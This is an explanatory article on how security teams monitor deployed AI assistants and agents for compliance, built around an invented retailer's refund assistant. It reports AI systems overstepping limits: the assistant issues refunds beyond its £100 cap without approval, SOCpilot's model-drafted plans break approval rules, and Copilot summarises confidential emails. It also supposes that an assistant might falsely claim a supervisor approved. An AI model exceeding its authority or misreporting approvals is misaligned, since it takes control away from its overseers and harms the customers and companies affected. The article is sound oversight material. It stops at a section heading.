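# How AI security operations teams check that deployed models follow their organisation's standards

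## What AI security operations teams do

AI security operations teams monitor AI systems in use, check what they write and do against an organisation's rules, investigate when something looks wrong, and respond. Both providers, which build or supply models, and deployers, which use them in their own work or products, need these teams. Much of the work concerns agents, which are models that can take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, as well as write text.

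A simple invented case illustrates the work. A retailer runs a customer-service assistant that may refund up to £100 on its own but needs a supervisor's agreement for anything larger. A customer writes in about a broken coffee machine, and the assistant refunds £240 without involving a supervisor. The payments system allows the refund because the limit is written only in the assistant's instructions.

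At a well-prepared retailer, an automatic check compares every refund with the limit and raises an alert within about a minute. An analyst reads the record of the conversation and finds no supervisor's approval. She then finds eleven other refunds over £100, all since Saturday, when a colleague rewrote part of the assistant's instructions. She switches off the assistant's access to refunds, which sends customers to human staff for the time being, and rings the manager who owns the refund policy. Nobody yet knows why the new wording had this effect. Security teams call this step containment, which means stopping or limiting harm before anyone fully understands its cause. In a post on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft also recommends starting containment before the cause is fully understood, and investigating at the same time.

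At a badly prepared retailer, nobody monitors the AI system. A clerk finds the refunds when she closes the month's accounts, or customers notice them first and tell each other. Microsoft warns that many organisations have not yet set up their AI systems to produce the signals that would reveal a problem, so they may first learn of one from complaints or social media.

### How a conventional security operations centre works

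The analyst's routine comes from an older kind of team, the security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's systems for security events, investigates them and responds. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines a SOC as the operational focal point for incident detection, analysis and response. According to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a SOC exists to limit the damage from attacks that get past an organisation's preventive controls.

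The work starts with logs, the records that computers, networks and sign-in systems produce as they run. Such records are generally called telemetry. In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post for the NCSC, David S describes how the team feeds the logs into a security information and event management (SIEM) tool, which correlates records from different sources, applies rules to them and issues alerts.

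A rule might look for twenty failed sign-ins to one account within five minutes, followed by a successful one from a country where the employee has never worked. The SIEM raises an alert when it finds that pattern, and an analyst triages it, which means judging how likely it is to be real and how serious it would be, then deciding whether to investigate and how soon. If the employee is on holiday and forgot her password, the alert is a false positive, a harmless case that the rule wrongly flagged. A false negative is a real intrusion that no rule caught, and it is harder to count because nobody sees it. If four alerts in a hundred turn out to be real, the rule has a precision of 4 per cent. When the analyst cannot explain the sign-in, she escalates it to someone with more skill or authority, and the team locks the account, finds out what the intruder touched and closes the way in.

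David S says these teams usually include analysts who triage, engineers who maintain the tools, some managers and sometimes people who study likely attackers. They often work separately from the staff who run the systems, so that the people who manage a service are not the only ones who check it. However, he notes that outside analysts may not know a particular project's architecture.

The *SOC Critical Function Guide* (2022), from the cyber security industry body CREST, lists understanding the organisation's systems, risks and weak points as the first function of a security operations centre (SOC). For AI, this includes knowing which assistants and agents are running, and many organisations do not know this.

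### Two meanings of one name

Security companies often use "AI security operations" for AI that helps a SOC's analysts. Red Canary, for example, uses it this way in a series on building agents, including one that triages reports of phishing emails. IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC* uses a similar label for monitoring the AI systems themselves, which is the job involved in the refund case and everything that follows. The two jobs sometimes overlap. A phishing agent that closes alerts by itself is also a deployed model that must follow rules, and somebody has to check whether the alerts it closed were harmless.

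*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates securing AI systems ("Secure") from using AI in cyber defence ("Defend") and from resisting attacks that use AI ("Thwart"). It lists AI that handles first contact with customers as an example under Secure, and "ensuring AI outputs follow organizational policies" as an opportunity under Defend. The second placement is defensible, since an AI tool may well do the checking, but it puts the check on the retailer's refunds in a different area from the assistant that makes them. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026.

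IBM, which sells security products, argues that conventional tools cannot detect when an AI system makes a bad decision while its infrastructure looks healthy. The argument holds better where the fault lies in the meaning of what a model wrote, because a tool that correlates sign-ins and network traffic cannot assess whether an answer is misleading. The claim is too strong for the refund case. A £240 refund leaves an ordinary payment record, and an ordinary SIEM rule would catch it if the organisation had sent its payment records to the SIEM.

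The job has no settled boundary, whatever it is called. Trust and safety teams, which enforce a platform's rules on harmful content, look at some of the same outputs, and Microsoft suggests that AI incident responders borrow those teams' methods of review and escalation. Compliance staff answer for the same legal duties. Engineers in machine-learning operations (MLOps) watch the same models for faults and falling performance. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace MLOps back to the quality checks of ordinary software development, and add that firms have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" for generative systems.

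Security work already includes some handling of harmful outputs. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the US research organisation, lists reporting paths for harmful outputs under "incident response and security operations", next to monitoring for unauthorised access and misuse. Practitioners are less sure where such reports belong. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" and added that it was still unclear.

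### What it means for a decision to match a standard

An organisational standard is any rule the organisation holds a model to, such as a security policy, a usage policy, a legal duty or an approval requirement. Saying that a model's decision matches a standard can mean at least five things, and the retailer's assistant could fail on each of them separately.

Permitted action is the easiest standard to check. Anyone with the payment record can see that £240 is more than £100. Permitted data is nearly as easy. The assistant may open only the orders of the customer it is dealing with, and access records show which ones it opened. Microsoft (2026) says that response teams reconstructing AI activity need to know which agents the organisation runs, what data each may reach, and whether the agent used that authorisation as expected. The last point matters because an assistant with legitimate access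 to the whole order system can still open the wrong file.

A standard may also require a procedure. Suppose the assistant must confirm the order number and record a reason before it refunds anything. A £60 refund without those steps breaks the rule even though the sum is well within the limit, and a supervisor's agreement can make a £240 refund compliant. An analyst needs to see the order of events to judge this, which is why teams are interested in an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

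With good records and a clear rule, a security team can judge by itself whether a model followed the standards on actions, data and procedure. It can judge only some questions about permitted content. An analyst can tell that the assistant insulted a customer or printed a card number in the chat, but a lawyer has to decide whether a sentence about the coffee machine's guarantee is a promise the company must keep.

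Checking whether a result is correct takes knowledge that security training doesn't provide. An assistant might refund £60 to the right customer, within its limit and with every step in place, when the law entitled her to £80. Only someone who knows the returns policy and consumer law would spot the error. The stakes are higher with medical advice. Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical guidance carries a fundamentally different risk from inaccurate trivia, and an analyst without medical training may not notice the inaccuracy. Rao and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a lack of ground truth, meaning reference answers already known to be right. Once a system is in use, such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. A team can therefore truthfully report that an assistant never breached its refund limit, even if half its refunds were wrong.

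### NIST's survey of the field

Rao and colleagues worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April and May 2025, the center held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. The first two were by invitation, one with 33 people from federal agencies and the other with 26 outside specialists. The third drew 157 attendees through NIST's AI Consortium. In all, about 200 outside experts took part. Alongside the workshops, the staff reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87, with a cut-off in June 2025.

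They drafted monitoring categories from the first papers, compared them with categories that three language models proposed from the same abstracts, and revised them after participants in the large workshop had drawn up their own. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into the six remaining categories. The table shows how each category applies to the retailer's assistant.

| Category | What it asks of a system | For the refund assistant | Part of AI security operations? |
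|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Did Saturday's change to the instructions alter how it handles refunds? | Where a fault leads to a broken rule |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Is it running, and are its logs arriving? | Mostly engineering, though every check depends on the logs |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand its answers? | Only at the edges |
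| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a customer trick it into paying out? | Yes |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws, standards, controls and guidelines? | Does it keep to the £100 limit and to consumer law? | Yes, centrally |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | What happens to shoppers and staff when most shops do this? | No |

NIST does not make the judgement in the last column, and Rao and colleagues warn that their categories overlap. For example, a customer who tricks the assistant into issuing a £240 refund has caused both a security event and a compliance failure.

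Compliance, the category closest to the refund case, received the least attention in both the workshops and the literature, along with operational monitoring. Participants reported that many organisations do not watch for breaches of their terms of service. The difficulties they raised about compliance mostly concerned what to look for, and much less how to look for it. For functionality, people broadly knew what to look for but wanted better methods.

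Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all "nascent", although everyone they consulted agreed that monitoring is needed. One reason they give is that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and AI systems are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. An assistant that kept to its limit in a thousand tests may still exceed it after deployment.

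The survey draws on notes, not recordings, of what practitioners told NIST, and it does not measure how often monitoring catches anything. It is still fairly strong evidence that the methods are immature, because the complaints came from people who do the work or study it. One of them did not know what the plan was supposed to be after someone found an anomaly.

### From standard to response

Such a plan has seven steps: standard, rule, record, check, alert, review and response. The standard is a sentence in a policy, such as "refunds above £100 need a supervisor's agreement". Somebody then has to turn it into a rule that people and machines can apply consistently, which means deciding, for example, whether two £60 refunds on the same order count as £120. The assistant and the payments system must record the amount, the order, any approval and the conversation, because the later steps can't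 recover missing information.

The check applies the rule to the record. A line of code can compare £240 with £100, but checking whether the assistant promised a refund it had no authority to give requires interpreting what it wrote. For this, a team may use a model grader, a language model that receives the policy and judges whether an output or a trajectory complies with it.

Checks also differ in where they sit in the system. A guardrail sits in the path of an input, output or action and can block or change it. A monitor watches outputs or trajectories and raises alerts, whether or not it can block anything. An approval gate holds an action until a named person approves it. The retailer's instructions required approval, but its software had no gate, so its monitor detected the £240 only after the money had gone.

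When a check fails, an alert goes to a person, who reviews the record and decides whether the rule was broken and how much it matters. The response can range from closing a false positive to taking the assistant out of service, and it often includes changing an earlier step. The retailer's easiest fix is probably to put the limit into the payments system, so that a £240 refund without an approval fails whatever the model writes.

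## Turning an organisation's standards into rules that can be checked

A check can only find violations that somebody has defined, so small choices about the wording of a rule affect which violations a security team sees. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an AI agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written company policies, and put an airline's policy in the agent's instructions. They found that 66.3 per cent of the agent's attempts to change a record broke the policy under a strict reading of a clause about asking the customer to confirm changes, compared with 36.8 per cent under a looser reading.

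### Splitting the refund policy into parts

Suppose the retailer has this refund policy: "The assistant may refund up to £100, and anything larger needs a supervisor's agreement. It must confirm the order number and record a reason before it pays. It must treat the customer fairly." The policy contains a limit, an approval requirement, a sequence of steps and a judgement, and each needs its own kind of test.

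The payments system can enforce the refund limit by adding each refund to any earlier ones on the same order and refusing the payment if the total is above £100. The programmer has to decide what the policy left open, such as whether delivery charges count and whether the limit applies to an order, a customer or a day. The code also doesn't capture the reason for the limit. If the retailer wanted to keep the cost of mistakes small, an assistant could pass every check and still defeat that purpose by wrongly refunding £95 on each of forty orders.

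For larger refunds, an approval gate holds the refund until a supervisor approves it, instead of refusing it. The retailer must decide who counts as a supervisor, and whether approval for £140 still holds if the assistant raises the refund to £160. It also needs evidence of approval that doesn't come from the assistant, which might write that a supervisor had approved when none had. For this reason, Yu and colleagues built a gate that takes its facts only from tool results and what the user wrote. The retailer should not accept the user's word as evidence of approval either, because a customer can also falsely claim that a manager agreed.

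Even a genuine approval doesn't show that the supervisor considered the refund, which is presumably the policy's purpose. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark v2, a set of recommended controls, suggests sending human reviewers only high-impact decisions and low-confidence outputs, and reviewing this process regularly so that the reviewers don't tire.

Rules about the order of steps can be harder to encode than they seem. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from τ²-bench's airline and retail policies, which a gate would then apply to the agent's tools. The model turned a clause about authenticating the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. This included the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that step. The retailer would make the same mistake if it blocked all tools until the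 assistant had confirmed the order number, because the assistant needs a tool to look the order up.

Some steps also happen in conversation and don't appear in a payment record. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy are procedural: they require the agent to obtain consent, look something up first or act in a certain order. A check that reads only the amount and the account number can't detect whether the customer consented. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a model that was checking the agent's actions, it let through no changes in 104 runs where one was needed.

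Software can search the conversation for keywords instead, but that fails when a customer uses different words. How much a team needs the conversation depends on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into Datalog, a language for writing logical rules. The retail rules could use the recorded state of each order, while the airline rules needed information from the conversation, such as the customer's reason for cancelling.

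Fairness can't be looked up in a database. A team can give the whole sentence to a model grader or a person, or break it into narrower questions, as *Think Before You Act* (2026) does with customer-service policies. There, a language model writes yes/no questions for an independent reviewer and a logical expression that turns the answers into a decision. It also writes code to check whatever can be determined from the records, such as whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. The retailer might ask whether the assistant told the customer about every remedy available to her, and whether it offered her the same terms as other people with the same fault. An assistant could pass both checks and still be unfair in a way nobody thought to list.

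Checklists can also be too strict. Kang and colleagues' checking model blocked 60 per cent of the actions it reviewed when it had only a generated checklist, against 44 per cent when it also had the original policy, which helped it identify items that did not apply. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the checklist-only version was instructed to block an action if it failed any item. Still, it's probably wise to keep the original policy sentence next to the questions, for human reviewers as well as for models.

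### Testing the rules before using them

Software applies a badly translated rule exactly as written, so the rules need testing too. Yu and colleagues started with 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. They checked for rules that blocked their own precondition or relied on information that the tool doesn't receive, and repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the airline's candidates and 13 per cent of the shop's for such faults. After all filtering, only 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop. They also replayed their rules over records of the agent working without a gate. One rule, from a domain they had used for development, would have refused 95.9 per cent of the relevant calls in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly.

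With the surviving rules in place, the share of attempted changes that were violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. Those figures come from simulated customers, and the rules cover what the agent does but not what it tells people. The gate also blocked some legitimate work. In a separate banking test, one rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or who appeared in past transactions. It blocked payment of a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

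Kang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival design, found a similar drawback in ToolGuard, an existing system that turns policies into code. ToolGuard raised the share of airline tasks that GPT 5.4 completed correctly in all four attempts from 46 to 52 per cent, but lowered the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72 to 58 per cent, because it blocked too many legitimate changes. The retailer could easily check for this problem by running its draft rules over last month's refunds. If a rule would have stopped refunds that supervisors were happy with, someone should rewrite it before it affects customers.

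### When several sets of rules apply

The refund policy is only one of the sets of rules that cover the assistant. The retailer also accepted the model supplier's usage policy when it signed up. Consumer law and any rules for the sector apply whatever the retailer has written. The retailer also gives the model instructions, often called a system prompt, which are usually the only version of the rules the model receives. If these instructions leave out a legal duty, the retailer is still bound by it, even though the model was not given it.

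The retailer can make its own policy stricter than the law or the supplier's usage policy, but it can't permit what either of them forbids. Suppose the policy bars refunds after fourteen days, but the law gives the buyer of a faulty coffee machine longer. An assistant that refuses the buyer a refund on day twenty has followed its instructions and the company's policy, but has put the retailer in breach of the law. An analyst who finds this case should take it to the manager who owns the policy rather than log it as model misbehaviour, and the analyst's team should stop enforcing the fourteen-day limit in the meantime.

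Customers also give the assistant instructions, for example to ignore its limit. Microsoft recommends telling the model to put the organisation's instructions ahead of anything a user writes. This is sensible, but it works only if the model does as it is told.

Sometimes the policy doesn't cover a case. The retailer, for example, may not have considered whether its assistant should be allowed to offer a £150 voucher. A check needs a default for such cases, and published designs use different ones. *PolicyGuide* (2026) has a checking model apply the policy's conditions and add none of its own, so an action that meets them can go ahead. For an agent's tools, Microsoft recommends listing the authorised actions and prohibiting everything else by default.

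The retailer could combine these defaults by blocking every tool it hasn't listed, which rules out vouchers until someone decides whether to allow them, and not inventing extra conditions for the refunds it does allow. An analyst who finds a gap in the policy should ask its owner to fill it, because settling it alone would mean making company policy without anyone's agreement.

### Response plans for 200 real incidents

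In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this sort on records of 200 closed incidents from the SOC of an unnamed financial organisation. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft a response plan for each incident, but not carry it out. The models chose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a computer, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a computer to service.

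The plans had to follow four rules. A computer had to be isolated if the records showed one specific sign that an attacker was controlling it remotely. Evidence had to be collected before a computer was restored, because restoring it can destroy evidence. The other two rules required approval for isolating a computer and for restoring one, since either can interrupt the business.

The researchers then ran each plan through a verifier, an ordinary program that contains no language model and always gives the same result for the same plan. The verifier inserts any mandatory action that is missing, puts evidence collection before restoration, and removes any action that needs approval and has none on record. If a plan only restores a computer, the verifier adds evidence collection, deletes the restoration, and records a violation for each change.

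Each model drafted two plans for every incident, one with the rules written out in its prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. Both prompts marked the actions that needed approval. For comparison, Barbieri and colleagues converted the analysts' recorded work on the same incidents into the same five actions.

| Who wrote the plan | Plans that broke a rule | Analysts' actions that the plans included | Planned actions that analysts also took, before and after the verifier |
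|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the rules | 36% | 76% | 83%, then 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the rules | 87% | 76% | 67%, then 93% |
| GPT-5.2, without the rules | 54% | 81% | 81%, then 98% |
| GPT-5.2, with the rules | 47% | 74% | 81%, then 97% |
| The analysts | 0% | 100% | Not applicable |

The verifier removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations, 466 actions in all. None of these removals lowered task recall, the share of the analysts' actions that a plan included. Recall could not have fallen, because the verifier removed only actions that the analysts had not taken. By the paper's own counts, the models proposed exactly 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts had not carried out. Violations were also bound to drop almost to zero, because the same rules define a violation and decide what to remove.

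More surprisingly, putting the written rules in the prompt raised Claude's violation rate from 36 to 87 per cent and lowered GPT's from 54 to 47 per cent, though Barbieri and colleagues call GPT's decrease borderline. They suggest that built-in safeguards, the way each model ranks instructions, its style of refusal or its planning preferences may have contributed to the difference, but they tested none of these. Nearly all of the change was in unapproved restorations, which rose from 65 to 173 for Claude and fell from 104 to 89 for GPT, while isolations barely changed.

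The format of the answers may be part of the explanation. The models could return only a list of actions, so neither could write "restore this computer once a supervisor agrees". When told that restoration needs approval, one model might leave out the step, while another might include it and leave the approval to the analyst who reviews the plan, which the verifier would count as a violation. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by letting the models mark an action as awaiting approval. If it's right, Claude's 87 per cent is less alarming than it looks.

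The study can't show that analysts follow policy better than models do. Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs to release, so they took approval for the analysts' isolations from the table that converts recorded tasks into actions, and the analysts' perfect score depends on that table. The rules on mandatory isolation and on collecting evidence first never applied. The researchers selected the incidents for variety from a single organisation, so the rates are weak evidence about other SOCs. Three reruns gave almost the same results, but a different prompt might not.

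Compliant plans could also be incomplete. Across the 800 plans, the models left out 515 administrator password resets that the analysts had made, and the verifier did not flag these omissions because no rule required a reset. Despite these limits, the study gives teams a good reason to measure compliance again whenever they change the model or the wording of its instructions, because the same wording may help one model and make another worse.

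### What published control sets ask for

Teams can start from published control sets, but these help more with process than with model behaviour. Microsoft's benchmark contains seven AI controls, all rated "must have". They require organisations to use approved models, filter inputs and outputs, write safety instructions, restrict what agents can reach, have a human approve critical actions, monitor the system, and keep attacking it themselves to find weaknesses.

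Some of these controls directly concern behaviour. The one on filtering includes checking outputs against the organisation's own policies, and the one on permissions calls for a manifest of what each agent may do. Microsoft's example is an IT support agent with read-only access to a single knowledge base. The benchmark can't supply the policies themselves, so the retailer still has to choose the £100 figure.

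The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an AI Controls Matrix with guidance for companies that build AI applications. That guidance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), covers 18 domains, and its audit domain is almost entirely about process. It calls for independent assessments at least once a year, a plan to correct any problems they find, and evidence such as logs and tests of outputs. The retailer could do all of this and still have no rule about whether two £60 refunds on one order need approval.

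The Alliance also tells assessors to consider ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. Such standards cover how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its work, so two retailers with very different refund rules could both meet this one. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody manages the AI system, but it does little to show that the assistant keeps to its limit.

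### A correct rule that did not work

In early 2026, some organisations found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, was not applying a rule they had set correctly. Customers can label emails and documents as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to restrict Copilot's use of them. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot may then cite a labelled item but should not use its contents in answers. Copilot Chat still summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items or Drafts folders.

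Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory, CW1226324, which attributed the problem to a "code issue". Customers first reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault and said nobody had gained unauthorised access. That may well be true, since people can already read their own drafts and sent mail, but Copilot still broke these organisations' rule against using the content at all. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent email often includes the earlier thread, so the exposed text may also have included messages from other people.

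An administrator who checked the settings in late January would have seen that the right rule was switched on, and could have discovered the fault only by testing what Copilot did. A writer at Office365ITPros ran such a test after the fix had arrived, sending a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The writer also argues that Microsoft could easily have checked the Sent Items folder before release, since confidential messages end up there. Customers can't repair Microsoft's code, but they can put a labelled message in each folder, ask Copilot about the messages every week and raise an alert if it reveals their contents.

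A rule can also work as designed and still allow something the organisation never intended. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts told John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that the problem is how much that includes. If someone has mistakenly given the whole company access to a folder of redundancy plans, Copilot can summarise it for any employee who asks. The permission check will pass and no alert will follow.

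## Recording what a model saw, said and did

When someone disputes a model's decision, the security team has to work from whatever the organisation recorded at the time. Asking the model again doesn't help much, since it may answer differently.

### The records behind one disputed refund

Suppose the retailer's assistant refunds £190 for a coffee grinder. The supervisor says she approved only £140, because the customer had paid the other £50 with a gift voucher. The customer says the assistant promised her the full £190, and she has already posted the grinder back. An analyst needs nine records to settle this, because each contains information that the others don't.

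| Record | What it holds in this case | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent identity | The signed-in customer, and which of the retailer's two assistants acted | Did the customer ask for the refund, or did someone else who had her order number? |
| Prompt | The customer's messages | Did she tell the assistant that a manager had agreed to £190? |
| System instructions and their version | The wording in force on Tuesday evening | Did the instructions mention vouchers then, or did someone add that later? |
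| Model version | The exact model that replied | Did the supplier change the model that week? |
| Retrieved documents | The returns page the assistant looked up, as it read at the time | Did the assistant rely on an out-of-date rule? |
| Tool calls and results | The order details it received and the payment it requested | Did the assistant ask for £190, or did the payments system alter the sum? |
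| Output | What the assistant wrote to the customer | Did it promise her £190? |
| Guardrail scores | The result of each check, and the score that triggers an alert | Did the check miss the problem, or did it never run? |
| Approvals | Who agreed, to what amount, when, and what she saw on her screen | Did the supervisor approve £140 or £190? |

With all nine, the analyst can reconstruct the evening fairly quickly and see that the customer and the supervisor are both telling the truth. The assistant looked up the order and got the supervisor's approval for £140. It then retrieved a returns page from 2023, under which refunds included any voucher. It told the customer she would get £190 and requested that amount. The payments system confirmed that an approval existed but didn't compare the amounts. A check on the assistant's promises gave the reply a risk score of 0.4, below the retailer's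 alert threshold of 0.5.

If the retailer hadn't recorded the returns page, the analyst would have seen an approval for £140 followed by a payment of £190, and would probably have concluded that the assistant had ignored the supervisor. She might have rewritten its instructions and left the old page in place, where it would cause the same error again.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Developers can use an existing format for these records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes semantic conventions, which are common names and structures for telemetry that tools from different companies can read. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation from start to end. The refund would produce a span for the agent's whole run and, beneath it, a span for each model call and each tool use.

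OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover much of what the analyst needs. They have separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that answered, which can help an analyst notice that a supplier has switched versions. Other fields hold the system instructions, the messages, and the details and results of tool calls, and a conversation identifier can link them. For a retrieved document, the conventions recommend recording at least an identifier and a relevance score. The retailer should also keep earlier versions of its documents, because an identifier alone might lead the analyst to today's returns page, which someone may have corrected on Wednesday.

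OpenTelemetry also has a standard event for evaluation results, which can carry a guardrail's score and an explanation of it. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry only records these results, and other software has to produce them.

Much of this content is not recorded by default. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the default telemetry includes model names, durations and token counts, which measure how much text a model read and wrote. It leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. A retailer that kept the defaults would know that its assistant had used the refund tool at 18:42, but not how large a refund it had requested.

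Developers who turn on content recording can store the content in the spans themselves. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as in testing. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. Many organisations keep only a sample of their spans to save money. Under the conventions, the step that uploads content should run even for spans left out of the sample, because otherwise the retailer might discard a conversation that somebody later disputes.

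The conventions are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found that they still had "Development" status and no official release there on 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for instance, renamed the field that identifies a model's provider, so an alert rule that searched for the old name could stop working after an upgrade without anyone noticing.

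OpenTelemetry (2026) points out in *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* that a blank dashboard can mean either that nothing has happened or that the reporting has broken down. The retailer can tell which by comparing the number of refunds in its payment records each hour with the number of refund calls in its telemetry. If the payments system shows thirty refunds and the telemetry shows none, the analyst knows that telemetry records have been lost.

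### Records scattered across systems

The retailer's records are also kept in different places. The assistant's logs contain the conversation, but a payments company records the refund, the supervisors' ticketing software records the approval, and the model's supplier may be the only one that knows the model has changed. Rao and colleagues list logs fragmented across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. They also cite a warning that, in large systems of agents, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

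Mismatched clocks cause a simpler version of this problem. If the payments company's clock runs twenty seconds slow, the £190 payment may appear to come before the approval, and an analyst who trusts the times will report that the assistant paid without asking. Passing one conversation number to every system lets her at least match the payment to the right approval and check the order another way. NIST gives no estimate of how often fragmented logs cause an investigation to fail.

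One partial remedy is a gateway, a single point through which an organisation sends its calls to models. A gateway can record the model, the cost and the response, so each development team doesn't have to build its own logging. However, Wang, writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, acknowledges that a gateway can't record planning, document retrieval or tool use that happens inside an application. In the grinder case, it might therefore miss the assistant's retrieval of the old returns page.

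Some activity never reaches these systems. Rao and colleagues note that employees with access to approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some questions. If a supervisor pastes a customer's complaint into her own chatbot account, the retailer will have no record of what she shared or what advice she followed.

### Microsoft's investigation playbook

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in Azure AI, its services for developers. In the playbook, investigators first establish who used the AI system, when, and through which service. They then find out what the system accessed and whether that was normal for the user. They review any alerts last, so that they can judge each one against the activity around it.

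The news site TechInformed describes how the playbook uses the company's products together. Purview, which handles data governance and compliance, records Copilot activity in its audit log. Security alerts pass through the Defender products, and Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, correlates the records. An investigator can build a timeline of one person's Copilot use, list the files, emails and calendar items that Copilot referenced, and then compare unusual access with the organisation's data loss prevention rules.

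The audit log does not contain the full text of prompts or responses. In a case like the Copilot fault of early 2026, the log could show that Copilot had referenced a confidential email, but an investigator would need the text of the answer to tell a permitted citation from a breach. The playbook refers investigators to other Purview tools for that text. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, routine monitoring of prompts and responses needs additional Azure capacity and can be costly.

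Copilot's records can flag a possible jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to ignore its rules. TechInformed reports that, under the playbook, investigators should treat the flag as a sign of a possible attempt, not a confirmed attack. An employee might trigger the flag by pasting a suspicious email into Copilot and asking whether it's dangerous.

More than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour is an outlier worth checking, but it doesn't prove misuse, because heavy users, automated workflows and testing can all produce that many. An alert at that threshold would also miss an intruder who takes over an employee's account and asks Copilot a single question about salaries.

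A signal is more convincing when a separate record supports it. For Azure, the playbook includes a search for alerts about passwords or keys in a model's response, followed within an hour by someone listing access keys or changing a deployment. This sequence suggests that someone may have used what the model revealed. Even if the search finds no such activity, the organisation still has to deal with the exposed credentials.

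The playbook also searches for agents that people can use without signing in, because investigators may struggle to connect such an agent's activity to a named person. The playbook works best for organisations that already have the necessary Microsoft licences. The retailer would have to add its own payment and approval records to settle the dispute over the grinder.

### Privacy and evidence

Full records of customer conversations contain home addresses, medical details and sometimes card numbers. If the retailer keeps less of this, curious employees and intruders have less to find, but the analyst also has less evidence to work with. Microsoft says that minimal logging, restricted retention and anonymised inputs make it harder to establish what a user saw, what data a model accessed or how an attacker manipulated it. It recommends settling this conflict before an incident. If the retailer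 deletes conversations after a week and the customer complains on the tenth day, it will have a record of the £190 payment but not of what the assistant promised her.

The separate store that OpenTelemetry recommends is one compromise. Most staff see only metadata, and an analyst requests the text when she has a case to investigate. The retailer has to run two systems, decide who can grant access at night, and make sure the references still work months later. The store also remains an attractive target because it holds all the text.

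Another option is to remove personal details before saving the text. Software can find card numbers fairly easily because they have a regular format, but it has more trouble with details that are sensitive because of their context. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations in which automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive sexual content. Software can also remove too much. If it deletes order numbers, the analyst may not know which purchase a customer was complaining about.

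The retailer could replace names with codes and have a separate team keep the key that links them. This stops a casual reader from recognising a customer, although Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still help identify a user. Some providers instead study conversations in aggregate, which can show that complaints about vouchers have doubled but not what a particular customer was told.

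The retention period can also vary between conversations. The retailer might delete ordinary conversations after thirty days and keep those with a complaint or an alert for longer, subject to any legal minimum. But if a problem raises no alert and is discovered late, the retailer may have already deleted the conversation. It should therefore check how long past complaints took to arrive before choosing a period.

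This retailer would probably do best to keep the full text of conversations in which the assistant makes or discusses a refund, stored separately, and only metadata for questions about opening hours. It would have to identify refund conversations by their content as well as by tool calls, because tool calls alone would miss those in which the assistant wrongly refused a refund and no payment followed.

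### What a model's written reasoning adds

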